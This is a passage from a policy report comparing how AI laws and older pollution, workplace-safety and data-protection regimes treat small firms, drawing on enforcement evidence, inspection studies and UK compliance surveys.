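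Whether the attorney general's office sends warnings will depend on its staffing. For the 2026–27 financial year, Colorado lawmakers gave the department $46,190 and assumed an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days' work a week. The law covers only half of that year, but the budget still gives little reason to expect inspectors to look for small violators. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered and how many firms missed the deadline. The report must separate developers from deployers but not small firms from large ones, so Colorado's data may have the same gap that GAO found in the federal data.

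The attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise is not binding. The Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asks for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules or, failing that, for rules that define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones. That definition would probably give a firm that deliberately broke the law once the same 60-day cure period as a firm that had never heard of the law. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also postpone the law.

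### Texas and its sixty days

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), covers developers and deployers of every size. It mainly prohibits conduct with a harmful purpose, such as building a system intended to encourage self-harm, discriminate unlawfully or produce sexual images of children. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation and can accrue daily, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Unlike the EU's caps, they are not lower for firms with lower turnover.

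Texas gives every violator a cure period. Under the statute as reproduced in FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, the attorney general must notify the firm and wait 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if the firm corrects the violation in that time, documents the correction and changes its internal policies to prevent another.

Texas has no equivalent of Colorado's exception for knowing violations, although the Texas prohibitions depend largely on intent. A firm that is harmful by design could run a prohibited service until it receives a notice of violation, then remove the service and keep the income. The state could argue that some harms can't be cured, and criminal law would still cover the worst of them, but people already harmed can't sue under the Act. The Texas cure period is a more serious concession than Colorado's because it can excuse the prohibited conduct itself, whereas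 in Colorado a firm can usually supply a missing notice late.

Texas also protects companies that discover violations through their own efforts. Like EPA's waiver, that gives a firm a reason to look for problems.

### Revenue and computing thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a small firm could afford. These developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act sets no fine for other covered developers that neglect their duties.

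New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law covers deployers unless they also train frontier models. Downstream modifiers with modest computing power are also excluded, even if they remove a model's safeguards. These exclusions reflect the laws' scope more than a concession to small firms, because legislators were addressing dangers they associated with building the largest models. As a result, neither law requires anyone to report a serious incident caused by a small firm's altered copy of a model.

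California's privacy regulator uses a different test in its rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business is covered if it meets any one of three thresholds: annual revenue above roughly $28 million, personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A ten-person company that screens 150,000 job applicants is therefore covered despite its low revenue. The number of people affected is a better measure of potential harm than staff or sales, but a clinic with 5,000 patients could harm them badly and still fall outside the rules.

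### Utah's supervised pilots

Utah's AI office can relax a rule for one company in exchange for close supervision. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the terms that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

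Under this conditional leniency, the company is exempt from the usual requirement but has to earn each reduction in supervision and show the state evidence before expanding the service. A small firm with a good system can pass through the stages without a large compliance department.

The early stages may include too few patients to reveal rare errors. Suppose each patient receives one prescription and the system makes a dangerous error in one case out of 50. The chance that the first 100 cases contain no such error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the doctor will probably notice the problem. If the error occurs once in 500 cases, the chance of seeing none is 82% in the first 100 cases and still 37% in the first 500. Restricting the system to mild treatments for acne makes a missed error less harmful, but the same numbers would be much less reassuring for a drug that can kill.

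### The Federal Trade Commission and Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and has used that general power against small AI sellers. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff described three of them as familiar types of deception involving business opportunities. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The fifth, against the writing service Rytr, was more contentious because the FTC objected to what customers might do with the product.

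Rytr sold a tool that wrote consumer reviews. The FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The agency argued that Rytr had supplied the means of deceiving shoppers, and that a service with little or no legitimate use was unfair in itself. Rytr settled and accepted an order banning it from offering review-writing services. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

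On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order. Ferguson was by then the agency's chairman, and he and Mark Meador, also a Republican, were the only members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the White House's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to revisit orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

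Its legal argument is that the original complaint identified no violation. Sellers can be liable for customers' deception if they supply deceptive marketing material, if their product is inherently deceptive, or if they know or have reason to know that a buyer will use it to deceive. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that Rytr knew of one. An honest customer could also use the tool to draft a review and then edit it. Ferguson had warned that makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable under the original theory.

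The reversal is right that the complaint lacked evidence that a fake review had been published, but the original case also had merit. Unlike ordinary writing tools, an AI tool can produce a thousand plausible reviews in an afternoon. Fake reviews are also hard to trace to the tool that wrote them, so regulators who wait for proof of publication will miss many of them. A test based on the seller's knowledge might also reward a small company for never checking what its customers do, although the phrase "reason to know" limits this somewhat.

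Neither side's argument depended on Rytr's size, so the reversal is lenient towards all sellers of AI tools with mixed uses, large or small. It does not protect sellers who lie about their own products, and the FTC cited its order against DoNotPay as the kind of enforcement it would continue.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses to tell users when they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, to label generated content, and to manage the risks of systems used in sensitive fields such as health care and lending. Failures such as not notifying users or ignoring a corrective order carry an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000).

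The Ministry of Science and ICT promised not to impose these fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. It also suspended fact-finding investigations except in grave cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. Firms can ask the ministry for guidance during this period. The relief applies to businesses of every size, though it probably helps start-ups most.

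A regulator learns less when it suspends investigations than when it suspends only fines. If the ministry had inspected firms and issued warnings, it would have learned how many had complied and whether the small ones lagged behind. From the first year, it can learn how many firms sought help, but little about what the others did. The exceptions to the suspension also depend on someone reporting a grave harm, which is more likely for a popular chatbot than for software in a small clinic.

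### Relief from paperwork and relief from harm

These measures differ in whether they excuse a missing document or the harmful conduct itself, and in whether only small firms qualify.

| Device | Depends on size? | What it mainly excuses |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA penalty reductions | Yes | Harm: hazards to workers |
| EPA waiver for self-reported violations | Yes | Both, if the firm corrects the violation |
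| Colorado cure period | No | Paperwork |
| Texas cure period | No | Harm, if the firm stops in time |
| California and New York frontier-model thresholds | Yes | Paperwork |
| Utah pilots | No | A rule, in exchange for supervision |
| South Korean grace period | No | Mostly paperwork, except in grave cases |

The clearest American example of leniency toward small firms that endanger people comes from OSHA and predates any AI law. In the AI laws, size thresholds remove duties to publish and report, while the Texas cure period, which can excuse harm, is available to multinationals too. Colorado's law leaves existing discrimination claims intact.

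But paperwork can matter to safety. In 1998 the House of Representatives approved a bill to suspend fines for small businesses' first paperwork violations. EPA and other agencies replied that many health and safety laws depend on the information firms record, and the bill never became law. The mine safety regulator told GAO, for example, that a mine without inspection records for its electrical equipment may not have inspected it. Colorado's notices have a similar function. A job applicant who never learns that software ranked her has little reason to complain, and an attorney general's office with two extra days of staff time a week is unlikely to find the case without her complaint.

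## What happened when pollution and workplace regulators went easier on small sites

AI laws are too new to show whether leniency towards small firms shifts harmful activity to them. Pollution and workplace safety regulators have gone easier on small sites for decades, long enough for economists to measure some of the results. The clearest evidence of such a shift comes from American air-quality rules.

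### Factories in clean and dirty counties

Since 1978 the US government has declared each year which counties meet national air-quality standards. Plants in a county that fails face much stricter rules. An existing polluter must install "reasonably available" control equipment. A new plant must reach the lowest emission rate available, pass a long review and offset every ton it will emit, usually by paying another polluter to cut emissions. In a county that meets the standards, only plants able to emit more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year must install the best available equipment, and the authorities consider the cost of that equipment.

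Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, used data on individual plants from 1963 to 1992 to compare counties that met air quality standards with counties that failed them. (Randy Becker is not the Becker of the expected-penalty model.) Failing the standards reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Bigger plants faced stricter rules and more enforcement, and industries with bigger plants lost the most. Production shifted towards companies that owned only one plant. An earlier draft (Becker and Henderson 1997) explains that in every industry these companies faced less regulation than the bigger plants of large corporations.

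So polluting activity, and some of its harm, shifted from strict counties to lenient ones and from closely regulated firms to less regulated ones. Becker and Henderson conclude that the shift to small new plants contributed to environmental degradation. A concession to large firms also contributed, by exempting big plants built before the rules from some of them. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems already on the market.

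The shift in production toward small plants is evidence that leniency mattered. Pollution equipment and permits have fixed costs, which large plants can spread over more output, so equal rules would normally favour large plants. The lighter treatment of small firms probably outweighed their usual disadvantage.

The 26% to 45% figure comes from comparing strict counties with lenient ones, and that comparison cannot easily separate plants that were never built from plants that were built in a lenient county instead. Suppose a strict county and a lenient one would each have gained 100 plants without the rules. If the rules prevent 35 plants in the strict county, the counts are 65 and 100. If 21 plants move to the lenient county instead, the counts are 79 and 121. The strict county has about 35% fewer new plants than the lenient one in both cases, but in the second case the two counties together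 still gain 200 plants, as many as they would have without the rules.

The study also does not separate lenient rules from lenient enforcement, since both varied with size. It therefore supports the claim that lighter duties and fewer inspections together can move harmful activity to small firms, but not that fewer inspections alone would have done so.

### Mortgages outside the banks

Lending is a second case, in which new technology arrived at the same time as a regulatory gap. Shadow banks lend money without taking deposits and face lighter regulation than traditional banks. Their share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and online lenders grew especially fast, according to *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018).

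The study used four changes that increased the burden on traditional banks: higher capital requirements, new treatment of the rights to collect loan payments, lawsuits over mortgages, and the closure of one federal supervisor, whose banks passed to another. Each change affected some local markets more than others, so Buchak and colleagues compared trends across those markets. Banks pulled back where the burden grew most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, the researchers attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. Customers also paid online lenders 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, apparently for better service, which suggests that technology attracted some borrowers by itself.

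Two caveats apply when comparing this case to AI. A shadow bank can be a very large company, so lending moved to less regulated lenders, but not necessarily to small ones. And the pressure came from tighter rules on banks, not new concessions to their rivals. A government can create a regulatory gap by adding duties only for companies at the top, as California and New York have done with their laws on frontier models. Seru (2019), who co-wrote the study, argues that any analysis of a banking rule should examine its effects on banks and shadow banks together.

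The debate about AI lacks an estimate like the 60:30 split. Open-weight models and lenient laws for small firms arrived within a few years of each other, so a writer with only a count of incidents could attribute all the growth to either one. Buchak and colleagues could separate the two causes because regulation tightened more in some places than in others, while the technology was available everywhere.

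### The exemption for employers with ten or fewer staff

Each year Congress forbids OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, to spend money on most enforcement against very small employers in low-hazard industries. OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024) sets out the terms and reports that they have not changed in substance since 1998.

Some small employers are exempt from programmed safety inspections, which an agency plans without waiting for a complaint or an accident. An employer qualifies if it has had no more than ten employees at any time in the past twelve months and its industry's rate of more serious injuries is below the national average. The rate counts injuries and illnesses that keep people off work, restrict their duties or move them to another job. Since 22 January 2026 the cut-off has been 1.4 cases per 100 full-time workers,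 according to OSHA's latest update. An inspector who learns on arrival that a firm qualifies must stop and leave.

OSHA can still act in several situations:

- an employee complains about safety or about retaliation;
- there is an imminent danger or a health hazard;
- an accident kills someone or puts at least two people in hospital.

After a safety complaint, OSHA can inspect these employers and issue citations, but it can fine them only for wilful violations and for those not corrected within a reasonable time. This is similar to Colorado's cure period. OSHA may also offer them advice and training.

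Small farms have a much broader exemption. If a farm has ten or fewer employees outside the owner's family and has had no temporary labour camp in the past year, OSHA cannot spend its budget on enforcing any standard there, or even offer the farm safety advice. States that run their own safety programmes can cover these farms and firms, but only with their own money.

Low hazard cannot be the reason for the farm exemption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025) gives the number of cases that employers reported per 100 full-time workers in 2023:

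| Staff at the workplace | All private industry | Farming, forestry, fishing and hunting | Health care and social assistance | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 11–49 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 50–249 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 250–999 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 or more | 2.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| All sizes | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Even the smallest workplaces in the farming group reported slightly more injuries per worker than private industry as a whole. Outside farming, the table shows by far the lowest rates at the smallest workplaces, which appears to support leniency.

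### Few reported injuries, many deaths

Death rates, however, were highest in the smallest establishments, according to RAND's *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk*, which examined OSHA's accident investigations from 1992 to 2001. An establishment is a single site, such as a shop or factory, and a firm may own many. In construction, small firms account for half the deaths but just over a third of the workers, according to Risk & Insurance's *Small Construction Firms Account for Half of Industry Fatalities*. If both figures cover the same workers, the death rate in small construction firms is almost twice that in larger ones.

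Worker deaths are linked more to small sites than to small firms. RAND's *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* reports that among workplaces with fewer than 100 workers, those owned by the smallest firms had the lowest death rates. At manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers, the death rate was 3.4 per 100,000 workers where the site was the whole firm and 21.7 where it belonged to a firm with 20 to 50 employees, according to Safety+Health's *Safety at small businesses*. One plausible reason is that an owner with a single workshop often works there, while an owner with three is usually away from each of them.

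RAND suggested in 2006 that the record of small single-site firms may justify lighter regulation, and that OSHA might concentrate on medium-sized firms with small sites. The inspection exemption is fairly consistent with that advice, since it is based on an employer's total staff and mostly covers single-site firms. OSHA's penalty discounts are not consistent with it, because they include medium-sized firms with small sites, the group in which RAND found the worst death rates. The death figures are more than twenty years old and the group's risks may have changed, but the discounts depend on a firm's total staff, regardless of how they are divided between sites.

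RAND also found that serious violations of safety standards contributed to most of the deaths. This makes enforcement relevant, but it doesn't prove that lenient enforcement caused the violations. Small sites may have older machines or less training for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

*Establishment size and risk of occupational injury* could not explain the low injury rates at small sites by the kind of people they employed, the kind of injuries they had or how often staff left. It drew on a 1988 national survey of workers, all compensated injuries in Michigan in 1986, and research on staff turnover. Under-reporting is therefore a strong candidate explanation. A small employer can leave a sprained back out of the records far more easily than a death.

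### What an inspection changes

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which gave researchers a better way to test whether inspections prevent injuries. Without random selection, inspected firms look more dangerous than others because inspectors often go where an accident has just happened. Inspections can also look more effective than they are, because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year with or without a visit.

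Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. The reductions lasted at least five years.

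The firms had an average of 34 staff, so the results are relevant to the fear that enforcement ruins small businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study also found no sign of lower employment or pay. The results for sales are less conclusive, as they are consistent with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

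In 2012 testimony to Congress, Levine put firms' average workers' compensation costs at $25,253 a year. A 26% cut saves about $6,600 a year, or nearly $33,000 over five years. He estimated the benefit of one inspection at roughly $230,000 when medical costs and lost earnings are counted more broadly, though he said this figure relied on many assumptions.

The Department of Labor's review of the study rates its causal evidence as moderate because the design was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not have the agency's original list, so they found comparison firms by matching industry, region and number of staff. Inspectors also had some say over which of the randomly selected firms they visited. However, the review notes that injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

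The same team later studied a true lottery, with less impressive results. Arnold Ventures funded the study and describes it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA randomly chose which of 13,251 workplaces with unusually high injury rates to inspect. Being selected reduced injuries involving days off work by 3% over that year and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures calls it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. Each inspection prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries and cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $4,250 per injury prevented. That seems good value, although the figure leaves out what employers spent on fixing hazards.

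Neither study covers the employers that Congress exempted from routine visits. The Californian firms had at least ten staff and worked in hazardous industries, and the federal lottery selected workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Inspecting a six-person accountancy office would surely prevent fewer injuries than inspecting a sawmill. The exemption may therefore lead to few extra injuries in such offices, but the studies don't support extending it to small firms that do dangerous work. Neither study measured whether the threat of a visit made uninspected firms more careful, which is another possible benefit of inspections.

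Levine's testimony also helps explain the low injury rates. His team measured injuries by compensation claims because inspectors often find incomplete injury logs and make employers improve them, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. If scrutiny raises reported injuries that much, firms without it will look safer than they are, and an exemption based on low reported injuries can help keep the reported figures low.

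### Advice instead of visits

Many regulators offer small firms help instead of punishment. *Do 'Carrots' Work?* (Stafford, 2011) tested such programmes, which include workshops, guides and advisory visits, among American businesses that produce hazardous waste. Help from the federal regulator, the EPA, increased compliance, which is consistent with firms breaking rules through carelessness.

Stafford cites examples from three states of businesses breaking rules they did not know about or misunderstood. Colorado officials found businesses that kept breaking storage rules because they did not know the rules applied to them. In New Hampshire, fewer than half of hazardous waste producers met the training requirements, and officials blamed a common belief that workplace safety training was enough. A study of chemical reporting in Minnesota found that ignorance explained missing reports better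 than deliberate evasion did.

But assistance can also reduce inspections. Where states ran their own assistance programmes, the smallest waste producers became less likely to be inspected, though federal assistance did not have this effect. A state office with a fixed number of staff may send its inspectors to give workshops instead. This is worth watching for in AI policy, where governments often present guidance and sandboxes as the friendly alternative to enforcement. In the 1990s, EPA held that assistance could not succeed without the threat of formal enforcement. Stafford found no particular relationship between the effects of assistance and enforcement, so her results neither confirm nor refute that view.

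### Why low-risk sites still need attention

No agency can inspect every firm, so most have to decide which ones to leave alone. Under risk-based regulation, a regulator allocates inspections and other resources according to the danger each firm poses to the regulator's objectives. This approach has been central to British regulatory policy since a government review in 2005, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also recommends it. Small firms tend to get low risk scores.

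Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, argue that no purely technical method can produce these scores. Regulators choose which dangers to count, and that choice is influenced by their theories of what causes harm, their resources, and their need to keep the confidence of politicians and the public. In Ireland, for example, the environment agency first classified the risks of household septic tanks on operational grounds, but political accountability later overrode that approach.

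Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors believed that checking the stability of each bank was enough. Baldwin and Black point out that this belief led them to miss the risk created by the connections between banks. A regulator that scores small firms one at a time can make a similar mistake if a thousand of them rely on the same flawed AI model, because each firm looks harmless on its own but all of them fail together.

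Low-risk sites can also matter because there are so many of them. Suppose ten large sites each cause 100 units of harm a year and 1,000 small ones each cause one unit. The small sites cause half the total harm, but each ranks below every large site. An agency that inspects the highest-ranked sites first may never reach them. It may also miss changes, because a score based on last year's activity is little use for judging a firm that has since bought new equipment. And firms that learn they will never be inspected have less reason to comply.

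None of this requires frequent inspections. In work on low-risk sites published in 2012, Black and Baldwin proposed a matrix for choosing a response based on both the nature of the risk and the nature of the firm. A dry cleaner with stable, well-understood risks and an owner who wants to comply may need only a leaflet and an occasional spot check. If the same owner starts using a solvent that can quickly contaminate a well, the regulator should visit, even though the owner's attitude hasn't changed. Another dry cleaner may have the same low risk score as the first but have ignored two letters about its waste. Advice won't work on that firm, so the regulator should inspect it before its score rises.

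This matrix does not include a firm's size. Size can be a rough guide to both sides of the matrix, since small firms often have less dangerous equipment and less expertise, but a regulator cannot infer willingness to comply from it. Among the three kinds of small AI user, a careless clinic and a firm that is harmful by design can have the same staff numbers and turnover but need opposite treatment.

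### The Gujarat experiment

The best argument for leaving many sites alone comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested what happens when inspectors visit more plants but can't choose which ones. Of 960 highly polluting plants in three districts, 481 were randomly assigned to the treatment group and 479 stayed under the usual system (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

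Each treated plant was due a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three visits a year. This more than doubled the inspection rate. An engineer and a scientist made each visit, and the regulator could shut a plant or cut off its electricity and water. Yet compliance among treated plants rose only slightly.

The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When they could choose, inspectors focused on suspected offenders, so half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

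Two differences may explain the apparent conflict with the Californian study, where random inspections worked. California drew its firms from industries it already knew to be dangerous, so its random inspections were already partly targeted. The experiments also measured different outcomes. A safety inspector can prevent injuries by pointing out an unguarded blade that the owner had not noticed, but the owner of a Gujarat plant that releases untreated waste probably knows about it and is saving money.

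The Indian result is strong evidence against spreading inspections equally across plants, but weaker evidence for ignoring small firms. J-PAL describes the target group as large enterprises, so the study did not compare large plants with small ones. The regulator neglected plants because it believed they were clean, not because they had few staff. The threefold advantage also comes from simulations, not directly from the experiment.

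Duflo and colleagues add that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An agency could get some of that information by inspecting a few plants at random each year, including plants it would otherwise never see. The Gujarat figures suggest that this would sacrifice little pollution reduction. Suppose an agency can make 100 visits, and each visit removes three tons of pollution if the agency chooses the plant and one ton if the plant is drawn at random. Choosing all 100 plants removes 300 tons, while choosing 90 and drawing ten at random removes 280 tons, about 7% less. The real loss would probably be smaller, since an agency would give up its least promising visits first.

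### From small plants to small AI users

Leniency towards small plants relies on the fact that a small site can do only limited damage, even if regulators are too lenient. A small furnace burns little fuel, and an employer with ten staff can injure at most ten employees. The American air rules used a more direct measure of a plant's capacity for harm, the number of tons it could emit.

Staff and turnover do not limit an AI user in that way. In the earlier example, 1,000 small sites each caused one unit of harm. Suppose instead that 999 small AI firms cause none and the last, a three-person company whose software answers medical questions for hundreds of clinics, causes 1,000 units. The total is the same, but the average across small firms no longer helps a regulator decide whom to inspect. The nearest equivalent of tons is the number of people a system affects and how badly it could hurt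 them.

Small AI firms could also fill a regulatory gap much faster than small factories did. A new factory needs land, machinery and permits, while a firm can rent computing power and launch an AI service within days. A website that loses its host can reappear elsewhere even faster. If large companies faced costly duties and small ones did not, the shift that Becker and Henderson found over decades might take months.

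So far, though, AI rules have created little gap in costs between large and small firms. Polluters shifted towards small firms because large plants were already paying for equipment and permits. Neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's disclosure duties have begun, so a recruitment company gains little by splitting into small firms to avoid costs that its large competitors don't yet have. The lower EU fines for small firms may change that once the high-risk duties begin. Until then, the mortgage case may be the better guide, because users can leave large companies that refuse certain requests for small ones that accept them. Pressure on the large companies then causes the move, even if no regulator has relaxed a rule for the small ones.

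Inspectors in Gujarat could also tell roughly which plants were dirty before they visited. AI authorities have few comparable signals about small firms, particularly those that run open-weight models on their own machines. Random checks could help authorities detect carelessness. If an authority inspected 200 small deployers and found serious failings in ten, it could estimate that about 2% to 8% of all such firms have them. But if one firm in 1,000 is harmful by design, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one. To find those firms, an authority needs complaints, tips from the companies that host them or process their payments, or investigators who search for their products.

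## How well small firms comply with data, security and AI rules

Lawmakers who ease enforcement for small firms usually have honest but careless firms in mind. Until AI authorities check a random sample of small deployers, the best guide to how well these firms will comply with AI rules is how well they comply with older rules on data protection and computer security. The most detailed figures come from the United Kingdom, which kept an amended version of the EU's data protection law after Brexit.

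### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to organisations of every size since 2018. GDPR.eu's *Millions of small businesses aren’t GDPR compliant, our survey finds* (2019) reported that about half of small businesses in Spain, the UK, France and Ireland were failing two basic duties: to explain in plain language what they do with people's data, and to have a lawful basis for using it. That half includes respondents who were not completely sure they complied. In Statista's *Share of European small businesses compliant with the General Data Protection Regulation*, which seems to use the same survey, only about 15% said their firm did not explain its data use clearly and 10% said it did not establish a lawful basis. GDPRWise's *EU Research* puts the sample at 716. Neither set of figures measures actual compliance, since a respondent who feels sure may still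 be wrong.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has better evidence on one narrow duty, which requires most organisations that handle personal data to register with it and pay a fee. The ICO's *Data Controller Study 2025* (2025) surveyed 2,320 organisations, 72% of them sole traders. Of those surveyed, 44% had registered because they had to, 17% were exempt, 7% knew about the duty but had not registered, and 25% had never heard of it.

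Some of the organisations that did not know about the duty must also be exempt. A quarter of those that knew about it were exempt. If the same share of the others were exempt, about 19% of all organisations were breaking the rule unknowingly and 7% knowingly, so ignorance would explain nearly three-quarters of the breaches. The true share is probably lower, because it is easier to tell a regulator's interviewer that you had never heard of a duty than that you had ignored it, and because the smallest organisations may be exempt more often.

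Some organisations also overrate their knowledge of data protection law. In the same survey, 78% called themselves very or fairly familiar with it, but only 63% were aware of the ICO and its work. So at least 15% felt familiar with the law but were unaware of the body that enforces it.

Most small organisations hold only a few names and addresses, but these gaps matter because some hold data on thousands of people. The ICO found that 65% of sole traders handled the data of fewer than 100 people in the past year. But 11% of organisations with two to nine staff, and 22% of those with 10 to 49, handled the data of more than 10,000. Because small organisations are so numerous, these figures imply that more than four-fifths of the organisations with data on that many people have fewer than 50 staff. Large companies may still hold most of the data, because one of them can have millions of customers,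 but a regulator that inspected only large organisations would miss most of those that could expose the data of more than 10,000 people at once.

### Security

Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office. The survey leaves out sole traders. One row of the table refers to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for firms with basic protections such as firewalls and up-to-date software.

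| | 1–9 staff | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses surveyed | 1,154 | 507 | 296 | 155 |
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Review risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Have heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

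EU law would treat most firms in the first three columns as SMEs and give them the same lower cap on AI fines. But on security policies, a firm with 200 staff is closer to a large company than to a five-person shop. If a lack of staff justifies leniency, that justification is much weaker for the largest SMEs than for the smallest.

The trend is mixed. Between the last two surveys, the share of firms with 10 to 49 staff that had a formal policy fell from 59% to 52%, and the share that had assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%. Both figures had risen the year before. Over the same period the smallest firms improved in some respects, and 43% now require a second proof of identity at login, up from 35%.

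The lower rate of reported breaches among small firms, shown in the last row of the table, is weak evidence that their risk is low, as with reported injuries at small workplaces. Firms can report only the attacks they notice, and larger firms are more likely to monitor their systems. They also have more staff whom a fraudulent email could deceive. A firm in the last column has at least 27 times as many staff as any firm in the first, but was only 1.6 times as likely to report a breach.

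Breaches also cost most firms very little. By their own estimates, the median business lost nothing from its most disruptive breach of the year, and 95% lost no more than about £4,000. These figures exclude customers' losses. If a clinic leaks a patient's file, the patient may suffer most of the harm, so even a well-informed owner may see little reason to pay for better security unless the clinic faces fines or compensation claims.

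### What compliance costs

Data protection law costs the typical small organisation little. In the ICO's 2025 survey, only 20% of organisations reported any cost from complying, and 63% of those put it below £1,000 for the year. That means at most about 7% of all organisations reported spending £1,000 or more. The most common expense was the registration fee, followed by software and staff time.

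The ICO also found that 70% of medium organisations and 59% of large ones said the law had limited their core activities at least to some extent, compared with 31% of organisations overall. One reason is that larger organisations handle more data. Another may be that many small ones have done little to comply. If so, the low costs they report partly reflect non-compliance, because organisations that do not know about the registration fee, for example, would not report paying it.

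Even a small sum can be a large expense for a very small business. In the survey, 44% of organisations had a turnover below £50,000. A £1,000 expense is 2% of sales for a business with a turnover of £50,000, but 0.01% for one with £10 million. Compliance also deters some firms from using new technology. Of the organisations that considered a technology and rejected it, 25% mentioned the effort of understanding what the law required. More mentioned the price (45%) or decided they did not need the technology (48%).

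This evidence is a poor guide to the cost of selling high-risk AI. A hairdresser complies with data protection law by keeping a client list safe and paying a fee. A start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants in the EU will have to test it, document the tests and run a quality management system, and most of that work is the same however few customers it has. The case for cheaper paperwork is therefore stronger for small firms that sell such systems than for the much larger number that only use AI.

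### AI use and written policies

AI use varies much less by business size than AI governance does. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. The first row below shows shares of the businesses that handle digital data, and the other rows show shares of those that use AI.

| | Sole traders | 1–9 staff | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250 or more |
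|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 40% | 41% | 51% | 58% | 82% |
| Have linked AI tools to other business systems | 18% | 27% | 31% | 31% | 57% |
| Have a formal written AI policy | 3% | 8% | 17% | 22% | 56% |

Across all sizes, 5% of AI users had a formal policy and another 12% had informal guidance. (The survey's summary gives 17% as the share with no policy, but the detailed results make clear that 17% have one.)

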